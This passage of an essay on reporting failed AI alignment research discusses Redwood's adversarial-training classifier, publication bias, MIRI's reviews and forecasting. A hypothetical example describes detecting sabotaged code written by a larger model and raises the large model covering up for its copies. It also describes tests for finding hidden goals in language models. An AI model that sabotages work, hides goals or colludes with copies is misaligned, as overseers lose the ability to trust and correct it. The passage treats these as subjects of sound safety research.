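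Another reader recalled that Redwood had meant to eliminate only the failures in which the model understood that someone was hurt. That might be possible even if nobody can prevent every mistake, which is a good reason not to treat the long record of failure with images as decisive. But this narrower goal also makes Redwood's experiment less informative, because the experiment could not reliably distinguish a model that failed to understand an injury from one that understood it and let it through.

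### How much should one failure change anyone's mind?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why execution matters so much. An approach is sound here if a competent team could eventually make it work on the task, and unsound otherwise. Suppose the two possibilities seem equally likely before the project starts. An unsound approach appears to fail 95% of the time, and the other 5% allows for lucky results and weak tests. A sound approach still fails 60% of the time if the team executes it badly, but only 20% if the team executes it well.

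Now imagine 200 such projects, half of them based on unsound approaches. If all the teams execute badly, 95 of the unsound projects and 60 of the sound ones will fail. Of the 155 failures, 95 are unsound:

probability of unsoundness after a failure = 95 / (95 + 60) ≈ 61%

If all the teams execute well, only 20 of the sound projects fail:

probability of unsoundness after a failure = 95 / (95 + 20) ≈ 83%

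A badly executed failure therefore raises the probability that the approach is unsound by only 11 percentage points, while a well-executed one raises it by 33. An outsider who can't tell how well the project was executed, and who considered good and bad execution equally likely beforehand, should expect 40 of the 100 sound projects to fail, which puts the probability at about 70%. If the team then shows that its execution was poor, the outsider should lower that estimate to 61%, which is still above the initial 50% because even a badly executed failure is weak evidence against the approach.

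The difficulty of the target matters for the same reason. If even a sound approach would fail 90% of the time on a first attempt, a failure raises the probability that the approach is unsound only from 50% to about 51%. Redwood's aim of never missing an injury was nearly that ambitious. Its training did make the classifier harder to fool with attacks like those used in training. The failure therefore counts against the claim that a first attempt at adversarial training can produce near-perfect reliability, but much less against the claim that such training helps.

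Execution matters less when interpreting a success. With the same invented numbers, 40 projects with a sound approach and 5 with an unsound one succeed despite bad execution, so a success makes it 89% likely that the approach is sound. Good execution raises this only to 94%. A quick and clumsy experiment can therefore be worth running if a success would be valuable, as long as nobody concludes from a failure that the approach is unsound.

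Starting odds can also explain why informed people react differently to the same failure. Someone who had followed the research on images might have started out 90% sure that Redwood's approach was unsound. The failure of a badly executed project would raise this to about 93%. The critics could accept everything Redwood said about its mistakes and remain about as pessimistic as before, because their pessimism came mostly from other people's failures.

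The weak point of this calculation is the 60%, because a team that chooses this number after failing can set it high enough to protect any approach from any result. The number would be more convincing if the team estimated beforehand how often a sound approach would fail with the planned model, data and time. Redwood made its admissions afterwards, but it had measurements to support some of them. The most important showed that the classifier had not learned from the examples it was given, so training on those examples was not a fair test of what a model can learn from them. This puts the project much closer to the 61% case than to the 83% one.

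### A second attempt

Redwood Research planned to try again with simpler tasks, where a program could check for failures instead of a person. It wanted to know whether a model has to train on the worst failures, how often researchers need to update it, and whether defences against weak attacks also work against stronger ones. These experiments would have tested most of the excuses it had given for the injury classifier.

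According to the adviser, the team tried several of these simpler settings and stopped after several months because it had made less progress than it wanted. He thought it could have stopped after one or two months. The team took longer partly because it was unfamiliar with earlier research, and it once spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem.

This second disappointment makes the approach look somewhat worse. In the example, an independent failure with equally weak execution would raise the probability that the approach is unsound from 61% to about 71%. The true increase should be smaller because the two attempts were not independent. Some of the same people worked on both and may have repeated the same mistakes. Redwood's decision to stop is stronger evidence that it saw more promising uses for its time than that adversarial training cannot work.

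Redwood's list of faults still shows what a fairer test would need: a classifier large enough to understand the task, a narrow definition of harm, frequent retraining, and rewards for attackers who find the worst failures. If a classifier built this way withstood a long, determined attack, that would be good evidence for the original idea, at least for the kind of harm it was designed to detect. Researchers would also need to compare it with an equally large classifier that had no adversarial training. Otherwise they might credit the training with an effect that had another cause, as readers of Redwood's first post did with the effect of the strict threshold.

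## Why do failures go unreported, and which norms would change that?

Redwood's list of faults can guide a second attempt only because Redwood published it. In other sciences, researchers often publish nothing about studies with disappointing results, and several teams have measured how often this happens.

### The file drawer

By convention, scientists call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, and a null result falls short of that. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described the worst case in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. Suppose 1,000 teams test treatments that do nothing. About 50 will get a significant result by luck. If journals print only those, readers will see 50 successes, while the 950 null results that would have corrected that impression sit in file drawers. Rosenthal called this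 the extreme view, but nobody could count the unpublished studies.

Counting unreported failures requires a complete list of the studies that researchers carried out. For *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits used the records of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. They traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, emailing the researchers when they could find no paper. About 60% of the studies with strong results had appeared in print, compared with about 20% of those with null results. Researchers had never written up 65% of the null results. TESS had approved every design and required large enough samples, so poor quality can't easily explain the difference.

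Journals seem to have contributed little to the underreporting. Once researchers had written up a study, the strength of its results did not significantly affect whether it was published. Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had prioritized other projects. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples that were easier to collect.

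The habit has weakened since then. For *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018. Those who won funding left only 28% of their null results unwritten, and journals accepted about the same share of the null papers they submitted (81%) as of the significant ones (82%). The published version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, interprets this as a sign that researchers now value null results more. But part of the improvement may come from a difference in method. Franco's team had a separate category for mixed results, whereas Moniz's team asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance, so some studies that once counted as mixed probably now count as null.

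Moniz and colleagues also followed researchers who ran their experiments even after TESS turned them down, nearly always with cheaper data. These researchers did not write up 41% of their null results. If cheap studies are easier to forget, null results should go unreported more often in machine learning than in survey research, because many machine learning experiments cost almost nothing.

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify 101,475 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of those that relied on statistics reported only null results in their abstracts. By rough arithmetic, if 2 papers in 100 report only null results, published successes outnumber published failures by 49 to 1. If 80% of all tests had succeeded, the ratio before publication would have been 4 to 1, so a success would be about 12 times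 as likely as a failure to be published. If 28% had succeeded, a success would be about 126 times as likely. Briggs and colleagues use a more careful model and also estimate a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They can't separate the effect of authors' choices from that of journals' choices, and some authors may have published a null result but left it out of the abstract.

Patients can be harmed when failed medical trials go unreported. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, researchers published 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results and 48% of those with negative ones. Doctors who rely on the journals will think the drugs work better than they do, and so will their patients.

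### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

The most thorough remedy so far is the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains the procedure. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow it. More than 300 journals now offer the format.

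*An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, taking the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Bias may not explain all of this gap, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. But the research in registered reports doesn't seem to be worse. In *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and did not rate the ordinary papers higher on any of 19 criteria.

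An alignment team could use registered reports for an experiment like DeepMind's comparison of autoencoders with linear probes, where the task, the baseline and the score were all clear in advance. MIRI could not have used them in 2017, when it was still looking for the right concepts and had no hypothesis to register. *Reporting all results efficiently*, another proposal for getting unpublished results reported, is similarly limited to research that tests hypotheses, and leaves exploratory work and formal theory for later. Registration is also harder to verify for computer experiments than for most surveys, because a researcher may be able to run one in an afternoon, and a journal cannot tell whether he saw the results before registering.

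### What machine learning has tried

Machine-learning researchers have complained about unreported failures for years but have seldom measured them. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) blames both researchers who don't report negative results and journals that don't select them, and says it is hard to tell how much each contributes. It also says that researchers often run experiments without first stating a hypothesis. Such experiments are easy to drop because nobody has to admit that they failed.

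Failures can also be published as successes. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) cites a review of one applied field, which found that 79% of the papers claiming to beat standard methods had used weak baselines.

Outsiders may not hear that a result is doubtful, even when insiders know. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) gives the example of Doc2Vec, a method that turns documents into lists of numbers. Researchers have cited the Doc2Vec paper nearly 14,000 times, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. A newcomer would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. In another case, someone noticed that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned version of the usual one. He said so on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because he thought the field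 would not value one.

Schaeffer and colleagues want the big machine-learning conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. A submission would have to show a serious fault in the central claim, method or assumptions of a published paper. The paper's original authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. Researchers could also submit criticism of their own work. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, set a precedent when it created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because its main track gave people too little reason to work on them.

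Smaller venues already exist. Computer-vision researchers held a first workshop on negative results in 2017, and in 2020 a series called ML Retrospectives invited authors to correct and comment on their earlier papers. But few people read such work. A critique published in the online journal *Distill* drew about 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticized. A prestigious track might change this, but Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques.

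The track would probably help alignment less than it would help machine learning in general. Reviewers would consider how influential the criticised work was, so a method with five adherents would rarely qualify. Alignment researchers also publish much of their work on forums, and MIRI never published its 2017 research. A revived ML Retrospectives that also accepted forum posts and unpublished projects would come closer to what the field needs.

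Nobody seems to have measured how many alignment projects end without a report. Navaie's sample of ten papers and Arb Research's list of inactive agendas both start from public documents, so they miss any project that left none. A foundation that made 200 alignment grants five years ago could look for public results from each one and email the recipients when it found none, as Franco and colleagues did. Until then, the figures from political science and psychology give alignment researchers good reason to suspect a problem, but don't show how large it is in their field.

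### What keeps researchers quiet

The most obvious reason failures go unreported is money. One of the founders of Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to automate AI safety research and wound down in 2026, wrote that a non-profit in this field effectively has one big funder to convince. A team in that position risks its next grant if it announces halfway through the current one that its idea isn't working. If the team keeps quiet, the funder may pay a second team to try the same thing, and someone with a better idea goes unfunded. Franco and colleagues suggested that funders could reverse the incentive by penalizing people who don't write up their results. For example, a foundation might hold back the last tenth of a grant until it receives a written account, whatever the outcome.

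An organisation that is hiring also has a reason to sound hopeful. MIRI was still expanding a year before it reported that its main project had largely failed, though it does not seem to have hidden what it knew. If an organisation does hide its doubts, recruits may give up other jobs and spend the first years of their careers learning techniques that their managers no longer believe in.

Researchers also worry about their reputations. The survey behind *Rethinking research assessment* covered more than 11,000 researchers. Only 30% of those who had obtained null results had submitted them to a journal, and many were afraid of rejection. Among those who published null results, about a fifth reported harm, such as worse career prospects, though another fifth said their careers had benefited. When well-known researchers keep quiet about a result they no longer trust, junior researchers suffer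 most. Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that people who can't reproduce work from a famous laboratory tend to doubt themselves, and that others criticise them unfairly.

Writing up a failure also takes time that could go into the next project, and any time it saves is other people's. A week of one person's work might save others six months. An engineer in Finland, for example, said in the same survey that a colleague had cancelled a planned study after reading the engineer's null result.

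The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to report a failure, because the details of a failed method might still help someone build more powerful AI or help a competitor. But silence leads researchers elsewhere to repeat the work, and it may harm the public if one company relies on a safety method that another has privately found inadequate. A team can usually say that it has stopped, when, and for what kind of reason, without revealing the method. Even this limited disclosure would have made the dispute over MIRI's nondisclosed research easier to settle.

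Some researchers don't report failures because they are loyal to an idea. They may give it a 10% chance of working, think ten more people should work on it, and fear that an honest report would drive away the three who already do. Newcomers then join overestimating its chances, and don't learn which part is hard until they reach it. Researchers can instead do what Taylor did when she published her doubts about the AAMLS agenda and still recommended the paper.

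### How researchers report failures now

An informal progress update is the easiest way to report a failure. Before it cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a collection of short notes on work that did not meet its standard for a paper. One reported that a training technique from Anthropic had done worse than the older method until the team modified it. Another described a failed attempt to test autoencoders on small artificial models whose workings the team already knew. The team said how confident it was in each result, and asked readers to treat the notes like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting.

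Research updates report small failures that would seldom be published otherwise. But they go out before the work is finished, and readers may not return for the final results. Kantamneni and colleagues posted early results on autoencoder probes some months before their paper, and their results were substantially more negative by the time they finished it. Updates are also written for specialists, and someone who joins the field two years later is unlikely to find the relevant one.

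A correction notice on an old post, like Redwood's, reaches readers just as they are about to rely on the claim. Adding one takes almost no effort, and MIRI could still put one at the top of *Creating Friendly AI*. But a notice doesn't reach people who got the claim from a talk, a citation or a copy on another site. Authors also have to control the page to add one, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper.

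A researcher can be franker in a personal statement than an institution can. Because Taylor was speaking only for herself, she could write that MIRI's official story had become somewhat misleading, but her readers could not tell whether her co-authors agreed that the work had reached a dead end.

Coordinal's postmortem is a good example of what an organisation can disclose when it closes. Coordinal wanted to build a platform on which a researcher could describe an experiment in a sentence and get back a finished report. The founder discloses that it received $125,000 from an investor and that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, turned down a request for $1 million. The postmortem also includes a chronology, a list of mistakes and an inventory of what the project left behind. The project had partial success on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the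 evaluation organisation METR, where the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, for roughly $30,000 of computing. The app did less well, and a friend who was shown it by the founder couldn't work out how to use it.

The founder blames Coordinal's failure on trying to do too much, showing its work to too few people, a constant shortage of money, and a split with two co-founders within four months. The founder also says Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, made some of Coordinal's software redundant. In the terms used earlier, this combines bad execution, a lack of people and money, and a better alternative. The account has useful lessons for other founders, including the warning that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than none, because people keep trying without enough money to succeed. But they can't learn from it whether automating safety research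 was a promising idea, since the platform never reached the researchers it was meant for.

Postmortems like this one have other gaps. The author showed the text to both former partners before posting it and chose to say little about the splits, which was considerate but left out one of the causes. The benchmark average excludes outliers, and the author mentions no independent check. Postmortems also usually come too late to help the organisations that write them, and the author wrote this one after the last big funding request had failed, when candour was less risky than it would have been a year earlier.

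Former staff, such as the theorist who left the Alignment Research Center, can criticise an approach while the organisation is still pursuing it. They know things that outsiders don't and no longer depend on the organisation for a salary. But people who leave are more likely than those who stay to have lost faith in the approach, so their views are not a fair sample. Their knowledge also goes out of date, as the theorist's had by the time he got a full answer.

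### What a useful report contains

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) recommends judging a negative result by whether the question matters, the experiments are rigorous and repeatable, the researchers examined other explanations, and the result would change what any reader does. It adds that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does. Few abandoned projects will meet that standard, but most could support a one-page write-up.

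Suppose three people spend eight months training a small AI model to spot sabotage in programs that a larger model has written. Their page could contain:

- the original goal: catch 95% of the sabotaged programs and wrongly flag no more than 1% of the honest ones;
- what they tried: three ways of training the small model, with the code, the number of runs and the ideas they dropped after a day;
- which verdict they mean: a simpler method did better, because a second copy of the large model caught 80% when they asked it to review the programs, and the trained model caught 60%;
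- rival explanations: the small model may not have understood the longer programs, and they tested only one size;
- what survives: a collection of 2,000 sabotaged programs, and the finding that the small model did well on short ones;
- what would justify a return: a small model that can explain what the long programs do, or evidence that the large model covers up for its copies.

Researchers need to state a definite goal at the start, because otherwise they can't report whether they met it. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method that its inventors called private without defining privacy. Carlini complained that nobody could write a paper breaking it, because there was no definition to break. Researchers doing conceptual work often can't give a percentage, but they can state the question they hoped to answer and what they would have accepted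 as an answer.

People are most likely to leave out the last item, since it requires thinking about a project they are tired of, but it may be the most useful to a reader five years later. Nobody outside MIRI could tell from Soares's 2020 verdict what new result should restore his hope. Smith and colleagues did better by naming the faults that someone would have to fix before they returned to autoencoders.

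### Could more reporting do harm?

A false report of failure can lead researchers to abandon a good idea, and such reports are easy to produce by accident. In 2025, researchers announced that a new defence for image classifiers did not withstand attack, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* describes a system for detecting faked videos that seemed to do worse than its rivals until the researchers changed how they trained it.

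A null result from a small study is weak evidence that a method doesn't work. For example, a test might have so little data that it would detect a real effect only 20% of the time, and would find one by chance 5% of the time when there was none. A null result from that test should raise a reader's probability that there is no effect from 50% to 95 / (95 + 80), or about 54%. Briggs and colleagues say that most tests in political science have too little data. If everyone published everything, readers would see many null results that should barely change their beliefs, and some readers would give far too much weight to a headline saying that a method "does not work".

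Rewards for refutation could also create the opposite bias. Journals accepted 80% of the null papers and 72% of the significant ones submitted by researchers who went ahead without TESS funding. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but other work has found that people prefer a failed replication to a successful one. Schaeffer and colleagues recognise that a track for critiques might attract quibbles and personal attacks, so they want original authors to have a say in the review.

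Forum readers may reward a confession for its tone. A frank list of personal failings is pleasant to read and makes the writer seem trustworthy, even if it contains no evidence about the approach. Coordinal's author admits to "a little too much ego", which may well be true but gives nobody a reason to favour or avoid automated research. It isn't clear how common this problem is. Redwood won some praise for its candour, but Coordinal's postmortem at first drew no comments. Readers who want substance could ask which decision a post like this would change.

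Readers have limited attention too. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn has argued that the file-drawer problem is unfixable and that this is fine, and points out that some researchers publish some of their null findings but nobody publishes them all. Alignment researchers don't need to publish all of theirs either, and could start with projects that took at least six months. If the roughly 600 people in the field worked in teams of three, and each team dropped one such project a year, their one-page reports would total 200 pages a year, about the length of a book.

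## How can a judgement of failure be checked?

Researchers who give up on an approach are predicting that more work on it would fail or take too long. Stopping the work removes the most obvious way to test that prediction. Philosophers of science argued about a similar difficulty in the 1960s, when they tried to explain how scientists can tell that a research programme is failing.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

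Karl Popper argued that scientists should give up a theory when a test contradicts it. Thomas Kuhn found that in practice they stay loyal to a framework despite many contradictions. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, looked for a position between the two. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, they change something in the belt, so no single result can refute the core.

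Lakatos therefore judged a programme by what these changes achieve. It is progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if they only explain away known problems. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, for example, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where their calculations had put it. They later explained Mercury's odd orbit in the same way, which seemed equally reasonable at the time, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed, Vulcan.

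Lakatos did not tell scientists to leave a degenerating programme at once, because some such programmes had recovered. Paul Feyerabend objected that this made the distinction useless as a guide to when to stop. Without a time limit, scientists can always wait a little longer for a recovery, but any limit would be arbitrary, since the programme might recover a month after it.

Lakatos answered that he was offering a way to judge a research programme's record, not a rule for when to abandon it. Scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record and the risk they were taking. Journals could still refuse to publish their papers, and foundations could refuse to fund them. Feyerabend thought that a rule that allowed scientists to do anything was not a rule, and he called Lakatos a fellow anarchist.

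Lakatos's method of scoring research programmes is still useful in alignment. For instance, supporters of debate changed its rules in response to the obfuscated-arguments problem. The change counts for more because the new version, prover-estimator debate, came with a new theorem and didn't just explain the problem away. But Feyerabend was right that a score doesn't settle what to do next. A small team with a deadline also has to consider what else its members could work on.

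### A wrong verdict and a right decision

Let T be the date by which a team needs a solution. If a solution would be equally valuable whichever approach produced it, the team should stop when

chance that the alternative adds of success by T > chance that the current approach adds of success by T

Both chances of success are estimated for the same people and effort, and include only the difference this team would make. If the two successes differ in value, the team should multiply each chance by the value of that success.

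Suppose five researchers expect AGI in eight years. They think their approach has a 60% chance of working eventually but only a 5% chance of working within eight years. An alternative has a 25% chance of working eventually and a 15% chance of working in time. Nobody else is working on either. They should switch, even though they think their current approach is more likely to work eventually. If the technical facts were the same but they expected AGI in 30 years, their current approach might have a 45% chance of working in time and the alternative a 22% chance, so they should stay.

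If the team switches and somebody completes the old approach 20 years later, the team was wrong if it said the approach could never work, but it was still right to switch. A team may also be right that its approach is a dead end, but then move to something with even less chance of success.

A success within the eight years would reflect worse on the team. If a critic had put the chance at 30%, the success would be six times as likely on the critic's estimate as on the team's estimate of 5%, which is a good reason to trust the critic more next time. It would not prove the team wrong, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20.

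### Repeating the work

Another team can run a failed experiment again, and how much they learn depends on what they change. Rerunning the original code can show whether the result was bad luck. Rewriting the code from a description can also expose programming errors, and using new data and models can show whether the failure depended on the old ones.

Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a real benefit. If two teams' tests would miss it for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is 4%. But if the whole 20% comes from a badly chosen dataset and both teams use it, that chance is still 20%. The probing studies of sparse autoencoders used different datasets but shared some researchers.

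Replication is harder when the failed work was conceptual, because nobody can rerun a three-year search for a definition. A second group could try the same problem without reading the first group's notes, then compare its record with the first group's. If both groups got stuck in the same place, the obstacle probably lies in the problem itself. But this takes as much work as the original research, and few researchers want to spend three years on a problem they know another team has abandoned.

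### Milestones and stopping conditions

A team can make its later judgement of failure easier to check by deciding in advance what would make it stop. In a public Q&A in October 2016, someone asked what would make MIRI's staff give up on the organisation (MIRI, 2016). Soares said he could be persuaded by becoming convinced that universities and companies would do all the important research anyway, or by learning that MIRI's research path was doomed and that the team's skills were not worth redirecting. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he would probably do something else if the research was too slow for the time he thought was left and steering the rest of the field towards safety also looked too difficult.

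These were sensible answers, and Benson-Tilsen's is close to one of the reasons Soares gave in 2020. But neither answer included anything an outsider could observe, so two people could look at the same year of research and disagree about whether it had been too slow.

Soares was more specific about success. In 2015 he named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. A year later he counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, and perhaps three. Naming the problems beforehand made it harder for him to pick out whatever happened to go well, but he still decided for himself what counted as serious progress.

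Even a precise milestone can lead a team to drop a sound approach. Suppose a sound approach has a 50% chance of reaching each six-month milestone, and an unsound one has a 10% chance. A team that stops at the first miss will drop 90% of unsound approaches and 50% of sound ones. If it stops only after missing the first two milestones, and the results are independent, it will drop 81% of unsound approaches and 25% of sound ones. Waiting for the second miss saves half of the sound approaches that the team would otherwise have dropped, but it also means spending another six months on most of the unsound ones.

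### Turning a verdict into a forecast

A milestone can't help check a judgement of failure once the team has abandoned the approach, but a forecast can cover what other people achieve if they continue with it. To be useful, the forecast must specify what would count as being wrong, which the Alignment Research Center's six-month forecast did not.

Suppose a team drops sparse autoencoders because they are "not likely to be a gamechanger", which is roughly what DeepMind's researchers concluded in 2025. Supporters could point to any later success and critics to any later failure, and both could claim to have been right. The team could instead publish a forecast with these terms:

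- the task: find the hidden goals in 40 language models, each trained by an outside group that keeps its training data secret, with two days for each model;
- the baseline: for 20 of the models, chosen at random, the investigators use prompts, linear probes and the model's written reasoning, and for the other 20 they can also use autoencoders;
- the threshold: they find the goals of at least eight more models with autoencoders than without;
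- the date: 31 December 2028;
- the probability: 10%.

The threshold replaces the word "gamechanger" with a specific gap. If autoencoders made no difference and the investigators had a 50% chance of success with each model, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

A supporter might put the probability at 50%. A common score for such forecasts is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If autoencoders pass the test, the team scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the supporter scores 0.25. If they fail, the team scores 0.01 and the supporter again scores 0.25. One result can't show that the team's 10% was wrong. But if the team made 20 forecasts of 10% and eight of the events happened, it would have been giving up on approaches too readily.

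Someone has to run the test, and a team that has lost interest in a method has little reason to pay for 40 models. If nobody else does either, the forecast will never be scored. A funder could pay for the test, and a journal could accept the plan as a registered report. Even then, the test would cover only one use of autoencoders, and a supporter who cares about another use should propose a different test.

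### What outside experts made of MIRI's papers

Outside reviewers can assess research without waiting years for a result. In 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It had found the institute's work especially hard to evaluate, so it set up an unusually thorough review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. The foundation asked for the selection to favour newer staff, partly because it wanted to know what another new researcher might contribute.

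All five results were in agent foundations. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

Each of the four written results had two reviewers from among the foundation's technical advisers, who were Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers, with one or two for each of these results. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the foundation's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

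The reviewers found the work in general "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support, though it called the second conclusion particularly tentative.

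The foundation decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but it still gave MIRI $500,000 despite the poor verdict on its research. MIRI announced this as its largest grant so far. The foundation thought that its reviewers might be wrong, that few other people were working on these risks, and that the field would benefit from a group with unusual views.

### How good was the review?

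The reviewers were well qualified, but few people were qualified to judge this work. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the one outside reviewer of the paper on self-reference estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Another paper, "Inductive Coherence", had two outside reviewers. When asked how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results, one wrote that they could not judge and the other left the question blank. An adviser who was sceptical of that paper thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged it.

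MIRI had partly created this problem by its choice of research. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that they had limited their agenda to problems few other people were studying. This is a good way for a small institute to avoid duplicating others' work, but it leaves few outsiders who know enough to judge it.

Before the Open Philanthropy Project's reviews of three MIRI papers came in, the foundation asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016) published his predictions afterwards in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, so anyone can compare them with the results. For "Inductive Coherence", he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find it mediocre, and 20% each to good and bad. Neither of the two reviewers was very impressed, which is consistent with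 his forecast. He gave the paper on self-reference only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but its reviewer called it exceptionally well written and "an important milestone". He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the main result of the third paper incorrect, but one outside reviewer found several problems in its proof and said that the result could not be established as it stood.

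Soares was therefore too pessimistic about one paper and too confident about another. Three papers are too few to say how good his judgement was in general.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Yudkowsky argued that ideas people could use in a safe AI would have simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If he was right, an unimpressed reviewer is poor evidence that the research is going badly. But MIRI could make the same argument if its research were bad, so it needed some other way to show whether the research was good. Soares suggested that MIRI's judgement would become easier to assess over time, as it solved problems or failed to solve them.

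Another weakness of the review was that the reviewers read the papers one at a time. In the discussion *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, someone defending MIRI's work conceded that two of the papers were technically unimpressive. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues had finished the proof in one of them in less than a week. The defender thought the impressive step was identifying an ability that the standard theory of an ideal agent lacked. Soares said that neither paper was very interesting alone, but that each described a different kind of good reasoning, and that the obvious methods for achieving the two kinds were incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. One of the foundation's advisers had noticed this conflict and could imagine becoming more excited about it, but still gave the paper a low rating.

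### What changed in 2017

Open Philanthropy had said that it would probably renew the grant after a year, and would want a stronger case for MIRI's research after two. Before the two years were up, its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before.

The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and considered outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made several more AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

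Taking all its advisers' views together, the foundation was still sceptical of the research, and it did not say that its 2016 verdict had been wrong. But it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which it considered enough to justify more funding.

One reviewer's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a whole agenda will succeed, especially when more than ten others were mostly unimpressed. But the others had mostly reviewed earlier, weaker results, and only two people had assessed logical induction in 2016. The change shows how much the verdict of expert reviewers can depend on which work they see and which experts are available.

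AI reviewers may reduce the effort such reviews take. *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper* (Costello, 2026) describes a working paper for which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The AI reviewers were competitive even with the best-rated human reviewers at Nature journals. Such a reviewer might have found the problems in MIRI's proof in an afternoon. But a good review of a finished paper is little evidence that an AI system can judge whether a research agenda is worth another five years.

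### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can settle some of the disagreements between MIRI and its reviewers. After the outside reviewer criticised the proof in the third paper, Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications that, according to Soares, confirmed the disputed steps. An outsider who can't follow the mathematics has to decide whom to trust. If MIRI had written the proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant could have checked that each step followed from earlier ones.

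This matters for failures too, because a theorem that rules out an approach depends on its proof, and a small error can get past several careful readers, as one did in the first version of prover-estimator debate. But a proof assistant checks only what people have written down. If they state the wrong theorem, or define "honest" in a way that leaves out the kind of dishonesty they were worried about, the program can still accept the proof. It also can't check whether a result is useful. Another reviewer of the third paper did not dispute its correctness but thought its setting was too general to be useful.

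### Did researchers give up on neural networks too early?

People who defend an unpopular approach often compare it to neural networks. Many researchers abandoned neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s, but nearly all advanced AI is now based on them. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple network that learns to classify its inputs. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such networks cannot do.

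The best-known limitation takes only a few lines to prove. A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and answers yes if the total is greater than a threshold t. To answer yes when exactly one input is 1, and no otherwise, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

w₁ > t, w₂ > t, 0 ≤ t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so the last condition cannot also hold. No choice of weights meets all the conditions, so training the perceptron for longer will not help.

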